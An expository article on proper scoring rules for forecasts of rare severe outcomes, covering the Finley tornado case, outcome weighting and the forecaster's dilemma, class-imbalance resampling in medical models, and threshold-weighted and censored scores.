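# Scoring rules that emphasise rare severe outcomes, and what they cost in ordinary cases

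## How forecasts of rare failures are scored

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast against the outcome and returns a single number. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace scoring rules to meteorology and say that economists and psychologists later adopted them. Machine-learning researchers now use them too. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, include them among the tools for checking whether a model's stated uncertainty is reliable. Some scoring rules put extra weight on rare, severe outcomes such as storms, financial losses or breakdowns. A model trained on such a rule may forecast those outcomes better but ordinary ones worse.

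### One failure in a thousand

Suppose a system fails severely about once in every thousand uses, and someone must forecast before each use whether it will fail. A forecaster who always answers "no failure" is right 99.9% of the time but misses every failure. A second forecaster, who catches half of the failures but raises a false alarm on one use in a hundred, is right only about 99% of the time and so scores worse. Accuracy gives every error the same weight, and with 999 ordinary uses for each failure, it depends almost entirely on the ordinary uses.

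Meteorologists met this problem in 1884, as Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*. J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States, and 96.6% of them were correct. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley had forecast a tornado 100 times and been right 28 times, and another 23 tornadoes came without a warning. Critics soon proposed other measures, which gave widely different scores. Gilbert's measure, which discounts the hits expected by chance, gave Finley 0.216 out of 1. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which he forecast one, which gave 0.523.

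Part of the problem is the yes-or-no format. A forecaster who puts the chance of failure at 0.1% and one who puts it at 40% would both answer "no", although their users should act very differently. Probabilities preserve that difference, but they need a scoring method that gives forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believe.

### Proper and strictly proper rules

Write $F$ for the forecast distribution, $y$ for the outcome and $S(F,y)$ for the score, with lower scores better. (Part of the literature flips the sign.) If outcomes really follow a distribution $G$, a scoring rule is proper when

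$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}[S(G,Y)] \le \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}[S(F,Y)] \quad \text{for all } F \text{ and } G.$$

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score.

Simple rules can fail this test. One example is the absolute error $|p-y|$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of failure and $y$ is 1 if failure occurs and 0 otherwise. If the true chance of failure is $q$, the expected score is $q(1-p)+(1-q)p$, which is smallest at $p=0$ for any $q$ below one half. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.1% therefore does best by forecasting zero, so the rule is improper.

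The zero-one score applies accuracy to probability forecasts, recording an error whenever the forecast falls on the wrong side of 50%. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives it as an example of a scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper. Forecasting the true probability gives the best expected score, but so does any other forecast on the same side of 50%. If failures occur once in a thousand uses, forecasts of 0, 0.1% and 40% all score the same.

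### Three scores

The **Brier score** is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome:

$$S_{\text{Brier}}(p,y)=(p-y)^2.$$

A forecast of 5% scores $0.95^2=0.9025$ if the system fails and $0.05^2=0.0025$ if it does not. If the forecast is $p$ and the true probability of failure is $q$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$. The forecast affects only the first term, which is zero only when $p=q$, so the rule is strictly proper. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters into "playing the system". His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice the modern ones.

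The **log score** is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, or of the probability density if the outcome is a continuous quantity:

$$S_{\log}(F,y)=-\log f(y).$$

With natural logarithms, the same 5% forecast scores $-\log 0.05\approx 3.00$ after a failure and $-\log 0.95\approx 0.05$ otherwise. The log score is also strictly proper, but it penalises ruling out a rare event far more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%. A forecaster who always states 0 has an average Brier score of 0.001000, and one who always states 0.1% averages 0.000999, a gap of one millionth. On the log score, the second forecaster averages about 0.008, while the first has an infinite score from the first failure onward.

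Severe failures also differ in how severe they are, and for that the forecast has to cover a range of values, such as the hours of outage that a failure causes. The **continuous ranked probability score (CRPS)** handles such forecasts. Let $F(x)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $x$. Then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx,$$

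where $\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}$ is 1 if the outcome was at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. For any single threshold $x$ the squared term is just a Brier score for the event "at most $x$ hours", and the integral adds these up over every threshold.

Suppose a forecast gives a 90% chance of no outage and a 10% chance of a ten-hour outage, and the outage lasts four hours. At each threshold from 0 to 4 hours, the forecast gave a 90% chance that the outage would last no longer than the threshold. It lasted longer, so each hour in that range adds $0.9^2=0.81$ to the score. From 4 to 10 hours the forecast gave the same 90% chance, and the outage did last no longer than the threshold, so each hour adds only $0.1^2=0.01$. The total is $4\times0.81+6\times0.01=3.30$. A ten-hour outage would have scored 8.1 and a twenty-hour outage 18.1.

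The CRPS therefore grows with the distance between forecast and outcome, and it stays finite even for an outcome the forecast ruled out. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the log score does not account for this distance. It harshly penalises a forecast with very low density at the observed value, even if most of the forecast's probability was close to that value. The CRPS is strictly proper for forecasts with a finite mean, and meteorologists use it more than any other score for real-valued quantities.

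### Calibration, sharpness and skill

A single average score combines several qualities of a forecast. One of these qualities is calibration, the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 5% of the uses given a 5% chance of failure should end in failure. In an early check of calibration, Brier sorted 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. When the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time.

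For continuous quantities, the usual check is to compute $F(y)$, the probability that each forecast gave to values no larger than the outcome $y$. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, show this with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. Each round draws a number $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. One forecaster knows $\mu$ and always issues the correct distribution. Another, the "climatological" forecaster, ignores $\mu$ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Both forecasters pass the check because their values of $F(y)$ spread evenly between 0 and 1.

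The forecasters differ in sharpness, the concentration of their forecast distributions, which depends only on the forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues hold that forecasts should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Proper scores reflect both sharpness and calibration. In this simulation, the expected CRPS is 0.56 for the forecaster who knows $\mu$ and 0.80 for the climatological one.

Raw scores like these mean little without a reference. Skill is the percentage by which a model's average score improves on that of a reference model. For the Brier score and the CRPS, whose best possible value is 0, it is

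$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\bar S_{\text{model}}}{\bar S_{\text{reference}}},$$

so the forecaster who knows $\mu$ has a skill of 29% over the climatological one. The reference matters a great deal. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather and climate research centre, puts the improvement of Finley's accuracy over random chance at 36%. With "always no tornado" as the reference, the same calculation on his figures gives minus 86%. There is a technical catch as well: Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although for the Brier score the advantage from gaming them fades as forecasts accumulate.

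The expected value of a proper score is miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. For the Brier score, miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the failure rate in the cases that received it. Discrimination measures how far those failure rates spread around the overall rate, and uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall rate. Suppose that the system that fails once in a thousand uses shows a warning sign in one use in a hundred, and that half of all failures follow the sign. The failure rate is then 5% after the sign and about 0.05% without it. Over a million uses, the uncertainty adds up to 999 points, and four forecasters would score as follows.

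| Forecast | Total Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Skill over "always 0.1%" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | −0.1% |
| Always 0.1% | 999 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 5% after the sign, 0.05% otherwise | 975 | 0 | 24 | 2.4% |
| 50% after the sign, 0.05% otherwise | 3,000 | 2,025 | 24 | −200% |

The third forecaster has found a sign that precedes half of all failures, and gains 2.4%. The fourth has found the same sign but overstates what it means, and scores three times as badly as a forecaster who ignores failures altogether.

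### Comparing forecasts and training models

A scoring rule has two uses, and the first is to compare finished forecasts. The forecaster with the lowest average score over a set of cases is preferred. Every forecaster must be scored on the same cases, because a good score may otherwise only mean that the cases were easy. With enough cases, a forecaster who issues the true distribution comes out ahead under any strictly proper rule. But Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. In the table, for example, "always 0" easily beats the overconfident fourth forecaster on the Brier score, but its log score is infinitely bad, while the fourth forecaster's averages about 0.011. Neither ranking is a mistake, because the two rules penalise errors differently, and whoever picks the rule decides how heavily each error counts.

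The second use is as a loss, the quantity that a model is trained to minimise. A forecast model turns some inputs $x$ into a distribution $F_{\theta,x}$ by way of adjustable parameters $\theta$, and training looks for

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}S(F_{\theta,x_i},y_i),$$

the parameters with the lowest average score on $n$ past cases. With the log score this is maximum likelihood, the standard method of classical statistics. Honesty is no longer the issue, since a model has no beliefs to misreport, but *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that strict propriety is still preferable when the task is to select parameters. Under an improper rule the search can settle on a wrong distribution even when the right one is available.

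Changing the scoring rule can change how existing forecasts rank, and when the rule is used to train a model, it can also change the forecasts themselves. For example, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that training on the CRPS tends to produce narrower forecast distributions than maximum likelihood does. Gneiting and Raftery saw the freedom to choose a rule as an attraction, because it lets a modeller match the rule to the problem. Waghmare and Ziegel observe that statisticians have built many rules aimed at high-impact outcomes and have found them useful for evaluation, but that few people have used them to fit models.

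### Body and tail

The analyst chooses a threshold beyond which outcomes count as rare and extreme, such as an outage of more than ten hours. Outcomes beyond the threshold form the tail, and common outcomes form the body. A body-tail trade-off occurs when forecasts of extreme outcomes improve but forecasts of common ones get worse. Wessel and colleagues found this trade-off in models of UK wind speed. When they changed the training loss to favour extreme winds, the forecasts of extreme winds became better calibrated, but the forecasts of more common winds became worse.

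The definition of propriety does not imply that emphasising rare severe outcomes must reduce accuracy in ordinary cases. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, a guide to software for scores that emphasise chosen outcomes, notes that if the weighted and ordinary versions of a score are both proper, the true distribution minimises both on average. A model that could match the true distribution would therefore not have to sacrifice accuracy in one range for accuracy in another. But almost every forecast in practice is imperfect, and changing the weight can change which of two imperfect forecasts scores better. The question is therefore when emphasis on the tail reduces accuracy in the rest of the distribution, and by how much.

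## Why scoring only the failures rewards false alarms

The most direct way to emphasise severe outcomes is to judge forecasts only on cases where one occurred. Newspapers and sometimes courts do this. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter, in a trial over their failure to warn the public. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) lists the case alongside press coverage of missed storms and of economists who had foreseen the 2008 financial crisis. People who check forecasts only after a catastrophe never see the false alarms, so a forecaster who always predicts catastrophe looks best. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

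### A forecaster who exaggerates

Their simulation shows how large the effect can be. As in the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, $\mu$ is normally distributed and the outcome is scattered around it, but the variances are now 1/3 and 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster knows $\mu$, and the "unconditional" forecaster is the same as the climatological one. A third, the "extremist", knows $\mu$ but shifts every forecast upwards by 2.5. Lerch and colleagues averaged the scores over 10,000 rounds, and then over only those rounds in which the outcome exceeded 1.64, the top 5%.

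| Forecaster | CRPS, all rounds | CRPS, top 5% | Log score, all rounds | Log score, top 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst of the three over all rounds, but over the top 5% it beats a forecaster who has the same information and reports it honestly.

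This happens because extreme outcomes are usually due in large part to chance. In rounds where the outcome is 2, $\mu$ averages 0.67, so the perfect forecasts are centred 1.33 too low on average, although nobody could have known that beforehand. The extremist's forecasts are centred on an average of 3.17, which is slightly closer at 1.17 too high. This upward shift is a large error in ordinary rounds, but the restricted score leaves those rounds out.

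The dilemma weakens when outcomes are easy to predict. If $\mu$ accounts for most of the variation, the honest forecast is already high before an extreme outcome, so adding 2.5 overshoots. Lerch and colleagues varied the share of variance due to chance and found that the perfect forecaster again scores better than the extremist once that share is small enough. When forecasts are scored by the squared error of their mean, the extremist scores better if chance accounts for more than about 61% of the variance.

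Selecting cases by forecast instead of by outcome avoids part of the problem, and Lerch and colleagues consider it sound for checking calibration. But Taggart (2021) shows in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* that it can still go wrong when two forecasters compete. He imagines a weather agency that compares two systems, A and B, on hours of heavy rain. B's maintainers see A's forecast before issuing their own.

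- If the agency scores only hours with at least 20 mm of rain, B's maintainers do best by forecasting the amount they would expect if at least 20 mm fell, however unlikely that is.
- If it scores the hours for which either system forecast at least 20 mm, they can enter exactly 20 mm whenever they expect that number to beat A's. This adds hours that favour B to the comparison.
- If it scores only the hours for which A forecast at least 20 mm, B's maintainers can no longer gain by misreporting. But A's developers can hold their forecasts at 19.9 mm and avoid the comparison altogether.

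### Why an outcome weight changes the best forecast

Scoring only the extreme cases is a form of outcome weighting, which multiplies each case's score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome $y$. A weight of 1 above the threshold and 0 below it ranks forecasters exactly as scoring only the extreme cases does. Gentler weights, such as counting each failure fifty times, keep the ordinary cases in the average, but the score is still improper. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) showed in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* that any weight that varies with the outcome makes a proper score improper.

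The proof takes one line. Let $g$ be the true density of the outcome and $S_0$ a proper score. The expected weighted score of a forecast $F$ is

$$\int w(y)\,S_0(F,y)\,g(y)\,dy \;=\; W\int S_0(F,y)\,h(y)\,dy, \qquad h(y)=\frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{W}, \qquad W=\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz.$$

The constant $W$ does not depend on the forecast, and $h$ is a probability density because it is never negative and integrates to 1. The integral on the right is therefore the ordinary expected score when outcomes follow $h$ instead of $g$. Since $S_0$ is proper, the best forecast is then $h$. A forecaster who believes $g$ therefore gets the best expected score by reporting $h$, which is $g$ multiplied by the weight and rescaled. The densities $g$ and $h$ agree only if the weight is constant over all the outcomes that can occur.

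If the weight is 0 below the threshold, $h$ gives ordinary outcomes no probability. Someone judged only on outages of more than ten hours therefore does best by always forecasting such an outage with certainty.

The yes-or-no case gives a simple formula. Let $q$ be the true chance of failure and $p$ the forecast, and count each failure $w$ times. The expected weighted Brier score is

$$wq(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2,$$

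and setting its derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$p=\frac{wq}{wq+1-q}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Weighting failures by $w$ multiplies the odds in the best report by $w$. If the true chance of failure is 1% and each failure counts fifty times, the best report is about 34%. For a true chance of 0.1% it is 4.8%, and for 5% it is 72%. In the 1% case, reporting 34% instead of 1% improves the weighted score from 0.490 to 0.332 but worsens the ordinary Brier score from 0.0099 to 0.116, nearly twelvefold. Someone who takes precautions at a forecast of 20% would take them in every 1% case, and 99 times out of 100 no failure would follow.

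One defence of the weight is that a missed failure may do fifty times as much harm as a false alarm. Precautions are then worth taking whenever the true chance of failure exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. Users can apply that cut-off directly to an honest forecast. Acting when the inflated forecast passes 50% leads to the same decisions, but the honest forecast also works for people who weigh the two harms differently. The inflated forecast is also easy to misuse, because a user who applies the 2% cut-off to it counts the extra harm of a missed failure twice and takes precautions at a true chance of only 0.04%.

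### A wind model trained on weighted outcomes

A model trained on an outcome-weighted score moves towards the same distorted forecast. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) show this with UK wind speeds in *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models*. They used two-day-ahead Met Office forecasts for 124 weather stations, each forecast consisting of 18 runs of a weather model. Their statistical model turns the mean and spread of the 18 runs, and the time of year, into a normal distribution cut off at zero. They fitted it to 21 months of forecasts and tested it on the next 15.

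One version of the model minimised the CRPS. The other minimised the CRPS multiplied by

$$w(y)=\min\!\left[1,\ \exp\!\left(\frac{y-a}{b}\right)\right],$$

where $a$ is the 90th percentile of observed wind speed and $b$ is its standard deviation. Winds above $a$ count in full, while a wind one standard deviation below $a$ counts for 37% as much. Wessel and colleagues adapted this weight from a scheme that Hess and Boers had designed for single-value forecasts of heavy rain.

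On the test data, the second version had a 9.5% lower weighted loss, so the training had lowered the loss as intended. When Wessel and colleagues looked only at winds above the 90th percentile, its CRPS was 26.3% better than the ordinary model's. But when they used all the cases to score its forecast probability that the wind would exceed the 90th percentile, its Brier score was 18% worse. It predicted extreme winds much too often, and the upper tails of its forecasts were far too heavy.

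The formula for $h$ explains much of this. Multiplying a normal density with standard deviation $s$ by $\exp(y/b)$ raises its mean by $s^2/b$ and leaves its spread unchanged. On a day when winds above $a$ are very unlikely, the weighted loss is therefore lowest for a forecast that is too high by about $s^2/b$. The model can produce the shifted distribution as easily as the correct one, so its form does not limit the distortion. The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids this incentive because it weights thresholds instead of outcomes. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, it ranks the perfect forecaster first again.

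### Oversampling and class weights

Modellers who predict yes-or-no failures often weight outcomes without calling it that. Some duplicate failures in the training data until they are as common as ordinary cases (oversampling), and some discard ordinary cases at random (undersampling). Others leave the data unchanged and give failures a larger class weight in the loss. Fifty copies of a failure add as much to the training loss as one failure with a weight of 50, and keeping one in fifty ordinary cases has the same effect on average. The argument applies to any loss that gives failures extra weight, including the reweighted losses used to train AI systems.

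If a share $r$ of cases are failures, balancing the two groups amounts to weighting each failure by $(1-r)/r$. The forecast odds should then be too high by that factor. Medical statisticians measure this error with the calibration intercept, the amount one must add to the logarithm of the forecast odds to make the forecasts right on average. A negative value means the forecasts are too high. The intercept should therefore be $-\log\frac{1-r}{r}$, which is −2.20 for failures that occur in 10% of cases and −4.60 for those that occur in 1%.

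In a simulation for *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) trained logistic regressions on the original data and on resampled versions, 2,000 times in each of 24 settings. Resampling made the models overestimate risk. Their median calibration intercepts were −2.1 or lower with 10% events and −4.5 or lower with 1% events, whereas those of models trained on the original data stayed between −0.05 and 0.03. An intercept of −4.5 means the forecast odds are about 90 times too high.

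They also predicted which of 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovary had cancer. With a cut-off of 50%, the model trained on the original data detected only 31% of the cancers, and resampling raised that to around 70%. Lowering the original model's cut-off to 19%, the rate of cancer in the training data, had about the same effect. If doctors had treated every woman whose estimated risk was above 30% in the resampled models, the result would have been worse than treating nobody, because of the unnecessary treatments.

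Van den Goorbergh and colleagues left class weights for later work, but the review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* discusses a suicide model that Sanderson and colleagues trained with a weight of 124/125 for people who died by suicide and 1/125 for everyone else. By the formula above, this 124-to-1 ratio turns a true risk of 0.8% into a forecast of 50%. The review points out that the study's own calibration curves show the resulting miscalibration.

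In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) found the same effect on a larger scale when they retrained models for ten medical prediction tasks covering about 606,000 patients. Resampling raised the Brier score by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. In a logistic model of coronary artery disease, which 11.1% of the patients had, oversampling produced an intercept of −2.08, the value the formula gives. The Brier score rose from 0.089 to 0.201, which is worse than the 0.099 that would have come from telling every patient the risk was 11.1%.

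### Undoing the distortion

If the distortion is a known factor on the odds, one can divide it out again:

$$q=\frac{p}{p+w(1-p)}.$$

This turns the 34% back into 1%. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) tested a correction of this kind on simulated data and data from a large stroke trial, using logistic and tree-based models. The corrected forecasts were generally much better calibrated than the raw ones and separated high-risk from low-risk patients equally well. The method cannot work if the ordinary cases had a weight of zero, because a model trained without them contains no information about how common they are.

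It also assumes that training has shifted the odds by the full factor, which doesn't always happen with flexible models. Andersen and colleagues describe a gradient-boosting model (a sum of many small decision trees) that predicts deaths in intensive care, which occurred in 4.6% of cases. Under the formula, the intercept after oversampling should have been −3.03, but it was −0.91. Dividing the odds by the full weight would have made them roughly eight times too low.

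A safer method is to estimate the shift from data with the true failure rate. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues brought nearly all their median intercepts back to about zero this way. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, tested the same correction on six types of model. It made the forecasts right on average, but when only 2% of cases were events, oversampling had also made most models' forecasts too extreme, which a single shift cannot fix. A correction with a second parameter might have fixed this, but they did not try one. Even after recalibration, resampling beat training on the original data in only a few combinations, all of them with random forests or support vector machines. In most settings, the correction at best recovers roughly what ordinary training would have produced.

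Inflated forecasts matter less to users who need only a ranking. The inflated forecast rises whenever the true chance rises, so a team with time to inspect the hundred riskiest cases would in theory pick the same hundred as it would with accurate forecasts. *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance* similarly defends resampling, arguing that a poorly calibrated model can still be useful in the clinic if the task is to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

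The results of Andersen and colleagues mostly support the claim that resampling preserves a model's ranking of patients, but they give little reason to resample to improve it. They measured ranking by the probability that a model gives a random patient with the event a higher forecast than a random patient without it. Resampling changed this probability by a median of no more than 0.01, usually for the worse. The exception was a model of low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised it from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. Undersampling lowered the probability substantially when there were fewer events, from 0.73 to 0.65 in a study of 5,636 people, about 3% of whom died of cardiovascular disease.

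The defence also applies only when one model ranks cases and all failures have the same weight. It does not cover the ranking of forecasters, which the extremist exploits, or weights that grow with severity, such as the one in the wind experiment. In that experiment, a forecast with standard deviation $s$ shifts upward by $s^2/b$, so uncertain forecasts move further than confident ones. If $b$ is 4 metres per second and both forecasts lie well below $a$, a forecast of 10 with a standard deviation of 1 moves to 10.25, while a forecast of 9.5 with a standard deviation of 2 moves to 10.5 and so ranks higher.

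## Proper scores that emphasise severe outcomes

A score can emphasise severe outcomes and stay proper if its weights depend on the thresholds at which it checks the forecast, not on the outcome. For example, an analyst can give the Brier scores that make up the CRPS more weight at severe thresholds. Gneiting and Ranjan called the result the threshold-weighted CRPS, although Allen traces the idea to Matheson and Winkler in 1976. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025), which uses it to compare an AI weather model with a physics-based one, describes it as the most widely used threshold-weighted score.

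### Three forms of the threshold-weighted CRPS

The first form inserts a weight $w(x)\ge 0$ into the integral that defines the CRPS:

$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(x)\,\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx.$$

If outcomes follow $G$, an error in the forecast probability at threshold $x$ adds its square to the expected Brier score there. The expected score of $F$ is therefore worse than that of the true distribution by

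$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(x)\,\big(F(x)-G(x)\big)^2\,dx,$$

which is never negative. The score is proper for any non-negative weight, provided the analyst fixes the weight without looking at the outcome. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2024), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, add that the choice should ideally lie with the people who use the forecasts and not with the forecaster.

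The usual weight is 1 from a threshold $t$ upwards and 0 below it, so the integral starts at $t$. The earlier forecast gave a 90% chance of no outage and a 10% chance of a ten-hour outage. Setting $t$ at five hours removes nearly all of its penalty for a four-hour outage but keeps most of its penalty for a twenty-hour one. If the outage lasts four hours, only the thresholds from 5 to 10 hours add to the score, which is $5\times0.1^2=0.05$, compared with 3.30 on the ordinary CRPS. If it lasts twenty hours, the score is $5\times0.9^2+10\times1=14.05$, compared with 18.1.

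The second form replaces every value below $t$ with $t$, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then applies the ordinary CRPS. Statisticians call this replacement censoring. In the example, the forecast becomes a 90% chance of five hours and a 10% chance of ten, and the four-hour outage becomes a five-hour one. The ordinary CRPS of that pair is again 0.05. In their paper on weighted training for UK winds, Wessel and colleagues prove that the two forms are equivalent. The part of the forecast below the threshold therefore affects the score only through its total probability.

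The third form is an expectation. Let $v(x)=\max(x,t)$, and let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent draws from the forecast. Then

$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}\,|v(X)-v(y)|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|v(X)-v(X')|.$$

For the four-hour outage, the first term is $0.1\times5=0.5$. The two draws differ 18% of the time, by five hours, so the second term is $\tfrac12\times0.18\times5=0.45$, which leaves 0.05 once more. This form is useful for models that produce samples instead of a formula for $F$. With $N$ samples $X_1,\dots,X_N$, the estimate is

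$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|v(X_i)-v(y)|-\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}|v(X_i)-v(X_j)|.$$

The score can be computed even if none of the samples passes the threshold. In that case, it is 0 if the outcome does not pass the threshold either, and otherwise it is the distance by which the outcome passes it. Wessel and colleagues also collected exact formulas for many common distributions and found that fitting their wind models with these formulas was faster and more robust than fitting them with samples.

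### Forecasts that tie

An all-or-nothing weight has a drawback, which is easiest to see with a few severity levels. Suppose an operator grades each use of a system from 0 (nothing serious) to 3 (the worst failure). A forecast consists of the chances that the grade exceeds 0, 1 and 2, and its total score is the sum of three Brier scores. Forecast A gives chances of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02, and forecast B gives 0.50, 0.10 and 0.02. Both give the same chances to levels 2 and 3, and they differ only in how they divide the other 90% between levels 0 and 1.

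| Level that occurs | A, all three thresholds | B, all three thresholds | A and B, no weight on level 0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.1004 | 0.2604 | 0.0104 |
| 1 | 0.5004 | 0.2604 | 0.0104 |
| 2 | 1.3004 | 1.0604 | 0.8104 |
| 3 | 2.2604 | 2.0204 | 1.7704 |

If A's probabilities are correct, B's total score is worse by $(0.50-0.30)^2=0.04$ on average. If the threshold at level 0 has no weight, A and B get the same score whatever happens. The true distribution still has the best expected score, but so does every other forecast with the same chances of passing levels 1 and 2. The weighted score is therefore proper but not strictly proper. The same limit applies in medical research when patients leave a study before the event of interest, so the data are already censored. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) points out that equal expected scores then show only that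 two censored distributions agree, and the full distributions may still differ.

Such ties may be acceptable to someone comparing forecasts of severe failures, but they are more troublesome in training. In their paper on tail calibration, Wessel and colleagues warn that the loss may have several equally good solutions, depending on the type of model. A training run could settle on either A or B, since the loss does not distinguish between them.

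They keep some weight everywhere instead, with $w(x)=1+\gamma\,\mathbf{1}\{x\ge t\}$, which amounts to minimising

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)+\gamma\,\text{twCRPS}(F,y).$$

For any $\gamma\ge0$ this score is strictly proper wherever the CRPS is. With $\gamma=4$, B is again worse than A by 0.04 on average, while an error of the same size in the chance of passing level 1 would worsen the average score by 0.20. The ordinary part of the score never disappears, but its share of the total shrinks as $\gamma$ grows. Wessel and colleagues give no rule for choosing $\gamma$. Because the two scores generally differ in size, the value of $\gamma$ has no direct meaning, and a modeller has to try several.

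A smooth weight that is positive everywhere also restores strictness. One of Allen's examples is the distribution function of a normal variable, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. But far below the severe range, such a weight can be so small that errors there hardly affect the score.

### Censored and conditional likelihood

The log score depends only on the forecast density at the observed value, so it can't be weighted by threshold. Forecasters in finance, who care most about large losses, at first multiplied it by a weight that depends on the outcome. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, objected that this favours whichever forecast puts more probability in the tail. They proposed two replacements.

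The censored likelihood score treats all outcomes up to the threshold as a single event:

$$S_{\text{cens}}(F,y)=\begin{cases}-\log f(y) & \text{if } y>t,\\ -\log F(t) & \text{if } y\le t.\end{cases}$$

For a general weight between 0 and 1, it is

$$S_{\text{cens}}(F,y)=-w(y)\log f(y)-\big(1-w(y)\big)\log\Big(1-\int w(z)f(z)\,dz\Big).$$

Both terms have a minus sign. Wessel and colleagues put a plus sign before the second term in their tail-calibration paper, apparently by mistake. With a plus, a forecaster would score better on every ordinary day by giving ordinary outcomes less probability.

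The conditional likelihood score counts only the cases that pass the threshold, and rescales the forecast to that range:

$$S_{\text{cond}}(F,y)=\begin{cases}-\log\dfrac{f(y)}{1-F(t)} & \text{if } y>t,\\ 0 & \text{if } y\le t.\end{cases}$$

Dividing by $1-F(t)$ removes the reward for exaggeration, but it also removes all information about how often the forecaster expects outcomes to pass the threshold. Forecast C gives a 0.50 chance of passing level 1 and a 0.10 chance of passing level 2, each five times the chance that forecast A gives. Both forecasts imply that one in five failures beyond level 1 will also pass level 2. The scores below use a threshold at level 1 and probabilities in place of densities.

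| Level that occurs | Conditional, A and C | Censored, A | Censored, C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.223 | 2.526 | 0.916 |
| 3 | 1.609 | 3.912 | 2.303 |

If A is correct, the censored scores average 0.375 for A and 0.743 for C. The conditional score is the same for both. Outcome weighting would reward C for its false alarms, but the conditional score neither rewards nor penalises them.

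Ignoring the differences between ordinary outcomes can reverse a ranking of forecasts, and sometimes the reversal is appropriate. *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vase with one silver, two orange and three blue balls. Jim wins a car if he draws the silver ball. He thinks the vase holds one silver, four orange and one blue, while his friend Pam thinks it holds two silver, one orange and three blue. Under the ordinary log score, Pam does better by 0.20 on average, mainly because she is right about the blue balls. The censored score treats orange and blue as a single outcome, "no car". Jim's forecast is then exactly right, and he does better by 0.07 on average.

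### Scoring the chance and the severity separately

The difference between the two likelihood scores suggests a general method. A forecast of severe outcomes has two parts: how likely the outcome is to pass the threshold, and how bad it will be if it does. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, score the two parts separately and add the results.

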